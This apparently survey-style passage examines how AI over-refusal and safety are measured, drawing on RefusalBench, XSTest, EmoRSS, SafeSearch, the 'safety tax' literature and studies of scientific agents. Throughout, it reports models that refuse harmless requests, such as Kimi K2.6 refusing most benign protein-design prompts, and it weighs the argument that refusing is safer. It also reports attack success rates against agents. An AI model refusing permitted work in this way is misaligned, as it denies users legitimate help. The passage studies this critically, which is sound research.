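XSTest, whose prompts Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand in ten categories, was the first test made to check whether models refuse harmless prompts. OR-Bench expanded this approach to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OR-Bench's results for 32 models, safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* showed no such pattern, so it seems to depend on which models and prompts researchers choose.

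XSTest is small for measuring modest changes. If the over-refusal rate starts at 5%, an unpaired comparison on 250 prompts has 80% power only when the rate rises by about 7 percentage points or more.

Another problem with large sets is that some prompts labelled harmless are not clearly harmless. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) quotes a request from OR-Bench for help with a fictional narrative that may resemble a deception. Either a novelist or someone preparing a fraud could ask this. A refusal may reflect overcaution or a different interpretation of the request from the labeller's. If a test contains many such prompts, its over-refusal rate partly measures disagreement about the labels.

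Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied this ambiguity in *Useless but Safe?*. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. For example, one user who is taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. They used a checklist of about 18 items to score how much of the harmless information the user needed was in each response.

The 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information when the user did not state the purpose, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the user stated it in the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had withheld information they possessed. Part of the increase may have a simpler cause, since a stated purpose also tells the model which information the user wants. Every stated purpose in the study was true by design, but a model used outside the study can't check whether a user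 is lying.

Their results also show that two models with the same level of safety can supply very different amounts of harmless information. The first responses of GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 had the same average harm score, 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but GPT-OSS-120B supplied 10.5% of the harmless information and GPT-5.4 31.4%.

### RefusalBench and the models that refusal rates misrank

RefusalBench, from May 2026, tests whether models refuse the right requests in protein design. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple describe the same kind of task but name different target proteins. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a toxin from a *Staphylococcus* bacterium (dual-use, meaning the work could be used for good or harm). Because the task stays the same,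 a difference in refusals within a triple should come from the target.

Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to 19 models five times, and a panel of three language models classified most of the responses. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The paper's text defines a refusal in more than one way, but its tables count direct refusals and deflections. The definition makes a difference for some models. For example, counting empty or off-topic responses instead of deflections lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts from 42.1% to 31.0%.

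To measure how well a model separates the prompts it should refuse from those it should answer, they use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = \text{refusal rate on prompts to refuse} - \text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}.$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything, nothing, or a random share of all prompts scores 0. For Grok 4.20, which refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones, J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. (The same quantity, applied to a judge instead of a model, is the denominator in the correction for judge errors.)

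The last column replaces the dual-use prompts with a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts that have no legitimate research context.

| Model | Refused, all | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
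| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses most often but ranks 13th of the 19 models by J on dual-use prompts, because it refuses benign requests almost as often as harmful ones. Grok 4.20 ranks first by J but seventh by refusal rate.

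The three Claude Opus versions resemble the invented case, in which a developer replaces one model with a stricter one. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that version 4.6 had refused. A prompt counted as refused when most of the five responses were refusals. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign and 2 borderline. J fell by 65%, from 0.667 to 0.234. However, version 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so this test could not have shown any improvement on those. Version 4.7 might be better at recognising other kinds of dangerous request.

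These rates may reflect the service around a model as well as the model itself. Of 2,223 refusals from the four Claude models, 2,218 were coded as citing a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this fits a small set of standard refusals, possibly from a filter outside the model. They estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 when responses are clustered by prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 when they are clustered by model. The wider interval is more appropriate because only four of the models came from Anthropic.

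Small differences in J deserve little weight. Each rate in a tier comes from 235 responses, five to each of 47 prompts. Grok 4.20 leads second-place Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.11. An unpaired test of this difference gives a z of about 2.7 if all 235 responses are independent, but only 1.2 if a model's five responses to a prompt always have the same outcome. DeepSeek R1 has the only negative J, −0.004, which comes from a single refusal among its 235 responses to benign prompts.

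### Which dual-use prompts should a model refuse?

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is open to dispute. A prompt's tier depends on the target protein and its source organism, not on the user's purpose. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might be part of an antidote or a diagnostic test. If most of the dual-use prompts deserve an answer, then Claude Opus 4.6's 100% refusal rate is a fault, and it is fairer to compare models on the plainly harmful prompts. Using those prompts raises Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score from 0.132 to 0.922.

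The case for refusing is that a model can't tell who is asking. Weidener and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens to students without expert knowledge. They also cite evidence that protein-design software can produce variants of hazardous proteins that DNA-order screening misses. A developer who takes these risks seriously might accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one dangerous answer.

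On the other side, a refusal stops legitimate work before it reaches the screening of DNA orders, which is a second safeguard. When a language model runs a chain of design tools, one refusal can end the whole process. RefusalBench was written by five employees of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, who have a stake in this question. They present the benchmark as a guide for researchers choosing a model to run such chains. But they acknowledge that it is unresolved whether strict filters prevent serious harm or mainly obstruct research. They also say that experts would have to label the borderline prompts before anyone could tell a justified refusal from an excessive one.

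Grok 4.20 has the highest J on both sets of prompts, but GPT-5.4 Mini's position depends on which set is used, since it refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts and only 10.7% of the plainly harmful ones. The tool that classified responses to the harmful prompts looked for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters and could miss a deflection, which may explain part of the gap.

### Trade-off curves

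Most models can be made stricter or more permissive, so a single pair of rates describes only one setting. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a subset of 36 prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three other models.

A trade-off curve plots a model's over-refusal rate against its unsafe rate at several settings. If the new model's point lies on the old model's curve, the developer could have had the same result by making the old model stricter. A new method is an improvement only if it moves the curve toward lower rates.

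Suppose the new model in the invented case refuses 9% of harmless prompts and the old one refuses 5%. The developer makes the old model stricter until it also refuses 9%, and its unsafe rate falls from 4% to 3.2%. Matching the over-refusal rates reduces the new model's advantage from 1 point to 0.2 points, and a test with 1,000 prompts is far too small to detect a difference of that size. If the old model has no adjustable setting, the developer can use random refusal as a weaker baseline. Raising over-refusal from 5% to 9% at random would cut the unsafe rate only from 4% to about 3.8%.

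Even without a curve, a reader can draw a conclusion when one model does better on both rates. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports some results like this and some that are less clear. It introduces SSRFT, a method that trains a model on the answers of an invented character who is honest, kind and competent, along with a small number of refusals. The paper compares SSRFT with ordinary fine-tuning on general conversations and refusals of the same harmful questions. The table gives each model's average attack success rate on five sets of harmful prompts and the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that it fully answered.

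| Model | Attack success, ordinary → SSRFT | Harmless prompts answered, ordinary → SSRFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 7.68% → 1.76% | 24.4% → 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.31% → 8.69% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 22.20% → 18.83% | 49.6% → 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.05% → 14.41% | 24.0% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.59% → 21.94% | 26.4% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.90% → 3.53% | 56.8% → 66.4% |

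SSRFT is clearly better on both measures for Gemma2-2B and Llama3.1-8B. It makes LRC-4B safer, and the model answers only two fewer harmless prompts, a negligible loss. The two Qwen2.5 models become much more helpful with little change in attack success. Qwen3-4B-Instruct becomes more helpful but less safe, and without a curve we cannot tell whether a milder version of ordinary fine-tuning would have done the same.

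Another pair of results from the same experiments shows that a small safety gain can be misleading. Pang and colleagues also trained Gemma2-2B on a smaller version of their data, without the everyday scenarios they had added for variety. This model's attack success rate was 0.67%, compared with 1.76% for the model trained on the full data. On harmful prompts alone, it looks better by 1.1 points, a relative reduction of 62%. But it fully answered only 9.6% of the harmless prompts, while the other model fully answered 42.0%.

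Even the models with the better results are very restrictive. After SSRFT, Llama3.1-8B still did not fully answer 46% of harmless prompts. Pang and colleagues state that the original models answered most such prompts but give no figures, so how much the safety training itself reduced full answers remains unknown.

### Combined scores depend on their weights

Researchers often combine the two rates into one number to rank methods. To do this, they must decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and their choice can change which method ranks first.

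Miao and colleagues studied models that refuse harmless requests more often when the user sounds distressed. For example, Llama-3.1-8B helped a calm user with a fictional narrative but told an anxious one to seek support. In their method, EmoRSS, they estimate how emotional wording shifts the model's internal activity towards refusal, then subtract an amplified version of that shift while the model is running, without retraining it.

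On Qwen3-8B, EmoRSS cut the refusal rate on emotional but harmless requests from 22.91% to 7.29%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. The published percentages imply that the 128 harmful requests came from three sources, with 64, 32 and 32 requests. The model complied only with requests from the largest source, where compliant responses rose from 1 to 4. Averaging the three sources equally gives the published rates, while pooling all the requests gives 0.8% and 3.1%.

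Three additional harmful responses can't establish that the model became less safe. Even if the original failure remained and the other three were new, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.25. They can't establish that it stayed equally safe either, because a rough 95% interval for the increase reaches 5 points. Miao and colleagues say themselves that their results don't show an absence of safety cost. Over the same test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 27 in 128 to 10. (The model also lost 3.5 points on a test of general knowledge.)

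The methods are ranked by the unweighted average of the two rates, where lower is better. The table shows that score for Qwen3-8B, recalculated with more weight on harmful compliance. AdaCD and SelfCD are earlier methods that reduce refusals by changing how the model selects words.

| Method | Harmful compliance | Harmless refusals | Equal weights | Harm counts 5 times | Harm counts 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
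| No change | 0.52% | 22.91% | 11.72 | 4.25 | **1.24** |
| AdaCD | 1.04% | 10.94% | 5.99 | **2.69** | 1.36 |
| EmoRSS | 2.08% | 7.29% | **4.69** | 2.95 | 2.25 |
| SelfCD | 18.23% | 2.60% | 10.42 | 15.63 | 17.73 |

EmoRSS ranks first if harmful answers and unnecessary refusals are weighted equally, AdaCD ranks first if a harmful answer is five times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, and the unmodified model ranks first if it is thirty times as bad. SelfCD would rank first only if unnecessary refusals were considerably worse than harmful answers.

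Youden's J also has implicit weights, since a one-point change in either refusal rate changes it by the same amount. The order of Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 would reverse if a point of missed dual-use refusals counted more than about 1.7 times as much as a point of benign refusals. If one request in 100 in real traffic were dangerous, weighting the two rates equally would make one missed refusal as bad as 99 unnecessary ones. A developer may well want a different ratio, but J has no parameter for setting it. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers apply their own weights.

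### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Counting refusals is also a poor way to measure harm when models partly comply with requests. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10% of them. The partial responses addressed the task but left out important elements or added warnings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly complied with 64.3% of dual-use prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused none of them but partly complied with 36.2%.

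About a third of the 540 hedged responses from the nine models mentioned a safety concern. The study did not grade the content of the responses, which could range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to harmless background information. A refusal rate does not distinguish between these, although the first is a serious failure and the second may be the best possible response.

Yuan and colleagues described OpenAI's safe-completion approach in 2025, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-5. It judges a response by whether it is safe and, if so, how helpful it is, rather than by whether the model refused. A good response to a dangerous question might explain the law, describe the risks or suggest a safer alternative, without giving operational details. A bare refusal is safe but earns little credit for helpfulness.

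*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. Training such an agent only to answer factual questions correctly made it less safe. On one set of 313 harmful prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model had an unsafe rate of 14.3% without search, 27.3% with search, and 36.3% after this training.

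SafeSearch adds harmful prompts to the training. A judge scores unsafe answers −1.5 and safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness, and safe search queries receive a small extra reward. The unsafe rate on the 313 prompts fell from 36.3% to 0.2%. On a set of 500 prompts written to bypass safeguards, it fell from 87.3% to 1.9%. Accuracy on three sets of factual questions stayed level or improved slightly.

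Averaging helpfulness over only the safe answers has the same problem as conditional unsafe rates, because each agent is scored on a different set of prompts. On the 500 difficult prompts, the average fell from 2.88 for the old agent, which answered about 64 safely, to 2.16 for the SafeSearch agent, which answered about 490 safely. This drop doesn't show that SafeSearch made the model less helpful. If unsafe answers count as zero, the average over all 500 prompts rises from about 0.37 to 2.12.

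Zhan and colleagues trained a version of SafeSearch without the reward for helpfulness, which provides the most informative comparison. On a set of 919 harmful prompts, its unsafe rate was 2.6%, close to the 2.2% for SafeSearch, so the average helpfulness scores for their safe answers cover nearly the same prompts. Those averages were 1.81 without the reward and 2.69 with it, so rewarding helpful content made the safe answers considerably more useful at nearly the same unsafe rate.

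A developer who selected models by unsafe rate alone would choose a less helpful one. Training that rewarded only safe final answers produced the lowest unsafe rate on the 500 difficult prompts, 0.3%, which is 1.6 points lower than SafeSearch's, but helpfulness was 1.38, compared with 2.16 for SafeSearch.

Scoring the output does not remove the need to choose weights. With the SafeSearch rewards, and leaving aside the part for search queries, an attempt at the most helpful answer has a higher expected reward than a bare refusal with a score of 1 whenever

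$$4(1-u) - 1.5u > 1,$$

where $u$ is the probability that the attempt turns out unsafe. That holds for any $u$ below about 55%. The trained model was far safer than this threshold allows, presumably because it found answers that were both safe and helpful. On requests where such answers are rare, the same rewards could favour taking the risk.

The approach relies more on the judge, which now has to assess two qualities. In SafeSearch, the same model supplied the rewards during training and the scores in the test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly.

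Answers that are individually safe may also add up to something harmful. Zheng and colleagues scored each conversation by its most harmful response, with 4 as the threshold for harm. The average for Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 1.5 after the first response to 3.9 once users had explained their harmless purposes over several turns.

SafeSearch also doesn't test the agent on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Its factual questions show that the agent can still answer ordinary requests, but a trivia question is easy to distinguish from a request for help making a weapon. The nurse who asks about overdoses could get a vaguer answer than before, and neither the unsafe rate nor the accuracy on trivia would change.

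## Before-and-after experiments on one model

Zhan and colleagues asked a search agent factual questions before and after safety training to see whether it had become worse at ordinary work. Comparing two versions of one model is the most direct way to hold capability fixed, provided the developer runs the same safety and ability tests on both.

### The alignment tax and the safety tax

Researchers call the ability that a model loses through safety training the alignment tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

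$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\text{before}) - \Phi(\text{after}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests. A negative tax means that the model improved. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the trouble of implementing a method as part of its cost, because developers are less likely to adopt a method that doesn't fit their existing training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much ability safety training removes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary one, and trained it on 1,000 safety examples. In one version the examples came from DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and in the other they came from SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. An automated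 judge labelled the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. They tested ability on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics).

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
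| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. The loss is too large to be due to chance, since the model went from solving 458 MATH500 problems to solving 244.

The evidence for a loss from SafeChain is weaker, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems, which accounts for almost half of the 7-point drop in the average. All three scores fell, but only the fall on MATH500 is significant in an unpaired test (z = 2.2).

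Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other models fit this conclusion less well. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only 1 point, or two questions, while the model's unsafe rate fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its unsafe rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

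Huang and colleagues' results also contradict *SafeChain* (2025), which introduced the data set as a way to make reasoning models safer without weakening them. But the two studies tested different treatments. The full data set has 40,000 examples and includes harmless requests, while Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all of them harmful requests. Like Huang and colleagues, *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports substantial reasoning losses for both SafeChain and DirectRefusal. Its own method, which puts a short safety reminder at the start of the model's reasoning, reduced harmful output by 74.5% in one model and 90.0% in another, reportedly with no loss of reasoning.

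### How much of the tax is avoidable

Results from 2026 suggest that the amount of ability a model loses in safety training depends heavily on where the safety examples come from. Xie and colleagues suspected that a model loses ability when it has to imitate another model's way of writing, so they had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. Its average on four ability tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones.

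That still leaves a loss of 9 points, and rewriting also lowered the average share of safe responses, from 99.5% with the original examples to 96.3%. On a different set of examples, R1-ACT, rewriting doubled the remaining reasoning score from 21.1% to 42.3% with no change in average safety, so safety and reasoning do not always conflict.

In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates the safety examples itself. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that even these examples do some damage, because the model must copy a fixed text from beginning to end. In their method, OPSA, the model writes a fresh answer during training. A frozen copy of the model, given extra safety instructions, computes the probability of each possible next word in that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's.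 Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes. They differ most in the first ten or so words of a response, where the model either refuses or begins to comply.

The table gives the change in percentage points after each kind of training. Reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the unsafe rate is the average over three sets of harmful prompts.

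| Model | SafeChain: reasoning | SafeChain: unsafe rate | ThinkSafe: reasoning | ThinkSafe: unsafe rate | OPSA: reasoning | OPSA: unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −12.7 | −19.2 | −7.4 | −46.9 | −3.7 | −50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.1 | −8.6 | −3.6 | −35.3 | +0.6 | −45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +6.7 | −0.7 | −26.2 | +2.5 | −25.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −1.4 | −22.2 | −3.6 | −31.3 | −0.3 | −41.0 |
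| R1-Distill-8B | −3.5 | −20.4 | −1.9 | −44.8 | −1.2 | −46.1 |

Safety training reduces reasoning performance less in larger Qwen3 models, but SafeChain reduced it more in the larger R1-Distill model than in the smaller one. SafeChain did not reduce Qwen3-8B's reasoning performance, but it did not make the model safer either. OPSA has the best reasoning result for all five models, but it also made every Qwen3 model refuse more harmless prompts, which reasoning tests don't measure.

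The results in this table don't fit a fixed trade-off between safety and ability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the alignment tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, though a developer can't assume that there is no loss either.

### Which version counts as "before"

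A model goes through several stages of training, and the stage chosen as the starting point can reverse the result. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve published versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from different stages of its training. On prompts from AILuminate, the base model had an unsafe rate of 35.4%. The rate fell to 4.8% after training on example answers, then rose to 9.8% by the end of the same branch. A developer could truthfully report that the finished model is 25.6 percentage points safer than the base model, or that it is 5 points less safe than the intermediate version.

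After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B reasons much better than the ordinary model it came from, but its unsafe rate is nearly twice as high. To credit a gain to one method, the developer should compare the model with the version from just before that method was applied.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A small test can easily miss a real loss of ability. If a test has 50 questions and the two versions' results differ on 10% of them, the standard error of the paired difference is about 4.5 points. The test would then miss a true loss of 5 points about 80% of the time. Finding "no significant drop" is therefore not enough to show that capability was kept, because a weaker test makes that standard easier to meet.

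A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts from the assumption that the model has lost at least $M$ points, where $M$ is the non-inferiority margin, and looks for evidence against that. If $\hat d$ is the observed change in the score, the model passes when the lower end of the 95% interval is above the margin:

$$\hat d - 1.96\,SE > -M.$$

Suppose the old model in the invented case scores 80% on a general test and the new one scores 79.5%, with a standard error of 1 point for the difference. (A test with 1,000 questions would give this standard error if the two models' results differed on about 100 of them.) The 95% interval for the change is −0.5 ± 1.96 points, about −2.5 to +1.5. The developer can rule out a loss of 3 points but not a loss of 1 point, so the new model passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 1 point.

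| Observed change | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Margin of 3 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 to +1.5 | No | Passes | Fails |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.0 | 2.0 | −3.9 to +3.9 | No | Fails | Fails |
| −5.0 | 3.0 | −10.9 to +0.9 | No | Fails | Fails |

In the second row, the model has almost certainly lost some ability, but less than 1 point, so it passes both margins. In the third row, the model fails both margins even though the scores are identical, because the test is too small to rule out a serious loss.

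Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a method called ESPG. ESPG tries random changes to the model's weights and moves the weights toward the changes that earn better safety and helpfulness scores, while a penalty keeps them close to their starting values. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem.

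Latif and colleagues give no interval for the mathematics result. An unpaired interval calculated from the two rates runs from −5.6 to +4.6 points, so ESPG would fail even with a margin of 5 points. A paired interval would probably be narrower, but calculating it requires the results for each problem.

After training with GRPO, a competing method, the model solved ten fewer problems than the original, and its score fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. This 5-point drop has a p-value of 0.09 in an unpaired test, so a developer who looked only for a significant drop could have reported that GRPO also preserved ability.

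These intervals leave out other sources of uncertainty in the experiment. Each method produced only one trained model, and the same judge supplied the training rewards and the main safety scores. Repeating a safety test could also change the result. In two runs with the same recorded settings, both choosing the most likely next word each time, GRPO's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one and 5.5 points below it in the other.

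### Choosing the margin

A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose a generous margin, so they should at least publish it before running the test. This is practical in AI research. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports measurements that its researchers had registered publicly in advance, and a margin could be registered the same way. Ideally, the people who would bear the loss, such as customers or outside reviewers, would help choose the margin.

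The margin should also depend on the size of the safety gain. A larger gain can justify a wider margin, but a one-point gain usually calls for a narrow one. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and, optimistically, that test results carry over to real use. In a million requests, a one-point fall in the unsafe rate prevents 10 unsafe responses, while a three-point loss of accuracy on the rest adds about 30,000 wrong answers. A developer who sets a three-point margin is willing to accept up to 3,000 wrong answers for each unsafe response prevented. That could be right if the unsafe responses concern weapons and the wrong answers concern film trivia, but the developer should defend the tradeoff openly.

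The limit on gains in ability should also depend on the size of the safety gain. In the invented case, the interval includes a rise in ability of 1.5 points. If the unsafe rate is 0.2 points lower for each additional point of ability, as in the earlier example, that rise would account for 0.3 points of the one-point safety gain. To keep that share below a tenth, the test would have to rule out a rise of more than half a point.

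Narrow margins need large tests. If the two versions' results differ on a share $q$ of the questions, and the true loss is $L$, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,q}{(M-L)^2}$$

questions. With $q$ at 10% and no true loss, that is about 870 questions for a margin of 3 points and 7,850 for a margin of 1. If the model has really lost half a point, a margin of 1 takes about 31,000. A developer who claims a one-point safety gain at equal capability may therefore need a larger test of ability than of safety.

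The same margin can also represent a different relative increase in errors on different tests. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 57% raises the number of errors per 100 answers from 40 to 43, while a fall from 97% to 94% doubles it from 3 to 6.

### Safety measures during pretraining

Most safety training comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when in pretraining safety measures start. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As safety measures, they rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, added conversations in which a model refuses harmful requests and, for some models, inserted a warning marker into harmful text.

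Three models began the measures at different points: at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, and after 60%. The two that started later saw only text that a filter had classed as safe until the measures began, and a fourth model saw only such text throughout. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model with only safe text was the least safe. With a sampling method that discards continuations that seem likely to lead to the warning marker, starting immediately worked best.

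| Safety measures start | Average of seven ability tests | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 19.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 22.9% | 6.1% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 21.1% | 5.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 4.9% |

Sam and colleagues see no obvious loss of ability from starting earlier, and possibly a small benefit. Average scores differ by at most 1.6 points. But scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, range from 5.8% to 12.7% and account for more than half of the gap between the highest and lowest averages. A developer who chose the 60% start for its safety would get a model that correctly answers fewer than half as many trivia questions as the model with the earliest start.

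Other tests in the set could hardly have revealed a loss. On CommonsenseQA, these models scored about 20%, which is what guessing would score with five options per question. The comparison also lacks a model that saw the harmful text without any safety measures, so it can't show how much capability was lost relative to ordinary pretraining. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models with an earlier start also saw more safety data, but note that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer.

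### Unchanged models in new software

Developers can also change how a model runs without changing its weights. Latif and colleagues did this with four sizes of Qwen3, which can be set to reason before it answers. Turning reasoning on raised the share of final answers that were unsafe at every size, from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest. The increase for the largest model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0535).

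Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, made a larger change by placing four OpenAI models inside five scientific agents. These agents are programs that give a language model instructions, databases and tools and call it repeatedly to complete a task. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests three times each to every agent and to the model alone, and counted a request as a failure if any of the three responses was harmful. For three of the models, they also compared accuracy on 50 GPQA questions. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 on the unmodified requests.

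| Set-up | GPQA accuracy | Requests with a harmful response | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 62% | 2% | 98.7% |
| In STELLA | 76% | 2% | 95.3% |
| In Biomni | 70% | 24% | 78.0% |
| In ChemToolAgent | 68% | 20% | 84.0% |
| In DrugAgent | 28% | 72% | 18.7% |

Compared with the model alone, Biomni and ChemToolAgent were less safe and had higher GPQA accuracy. DrugAgent was also less safe, but its accuracy was far lower. STELLA's accuracy was 14 points higher, and its safety did not change. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted the change in safety from the change in GPQA accuracy.

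ChemToolAgent's 6-point advantage on GPQA is three questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. The increase in its failures from 1 request to 10 is harder to attribute to chance, because the exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.01 even if the original failure disappeared and all 10 were new. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that ChemToolAgent made GPT-5.2 less safe, but not that it made the model better at science.

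Refusal rates help show whether a model is declining to do harm or is unable to do it. With GPT-6-Luna, DrugAgent cut the average refusal rate from 46.0% to 8.7%, yet the average rate of harmful responses also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. A developer who looked only at harmful responses would have recorded a safety gain of 1.4 percentage points. Most responses were neither detected refusals nor successful harmful answers, and some may have failed for technical reasons. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve.

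Testing with direct requests also missed some of the risk. An attack that adapts to the model's replies succeeded on 2% of the requests against GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside an agent. However, CACTUS, the fifth agent, reduced the same attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

Turning a model into an agent also changes several things at once, since an agent combines instructions, tools, memory and repeated calls to the model. Lee and colleagues switched off some of these parts and found mostly small effects. With GPT-5.5 in STELLA, for example, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54% of requests with everything on, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. Because the parts depend on one another, the researchers could not determine which parts made the models less safe.

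### Ability tests that can reveal a loss

A useful control tests the abilities that safety training is likely to damage. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that safety training in models that take images and text mainly lowered scores on tests that need complex reasoning, and largely did not affect scores on simple questions about images. A developer who used only the simple tests would have found almost no loss of capability.

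Tests that a model has nearly mastered have the same weakness. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and both versions of a model always solve 450 of them. On the other 50, safety training cuts the success rate from 80% to 60%. This 20-point loss on the hard problems lowers the total score by only 2 points, from 98% to 96%. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B started at 95.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and lost 0.4 points after OPSA. It lost 0.6 points from 97.0% on MATH500 and 2.2 points from 58.8% on GPQA.

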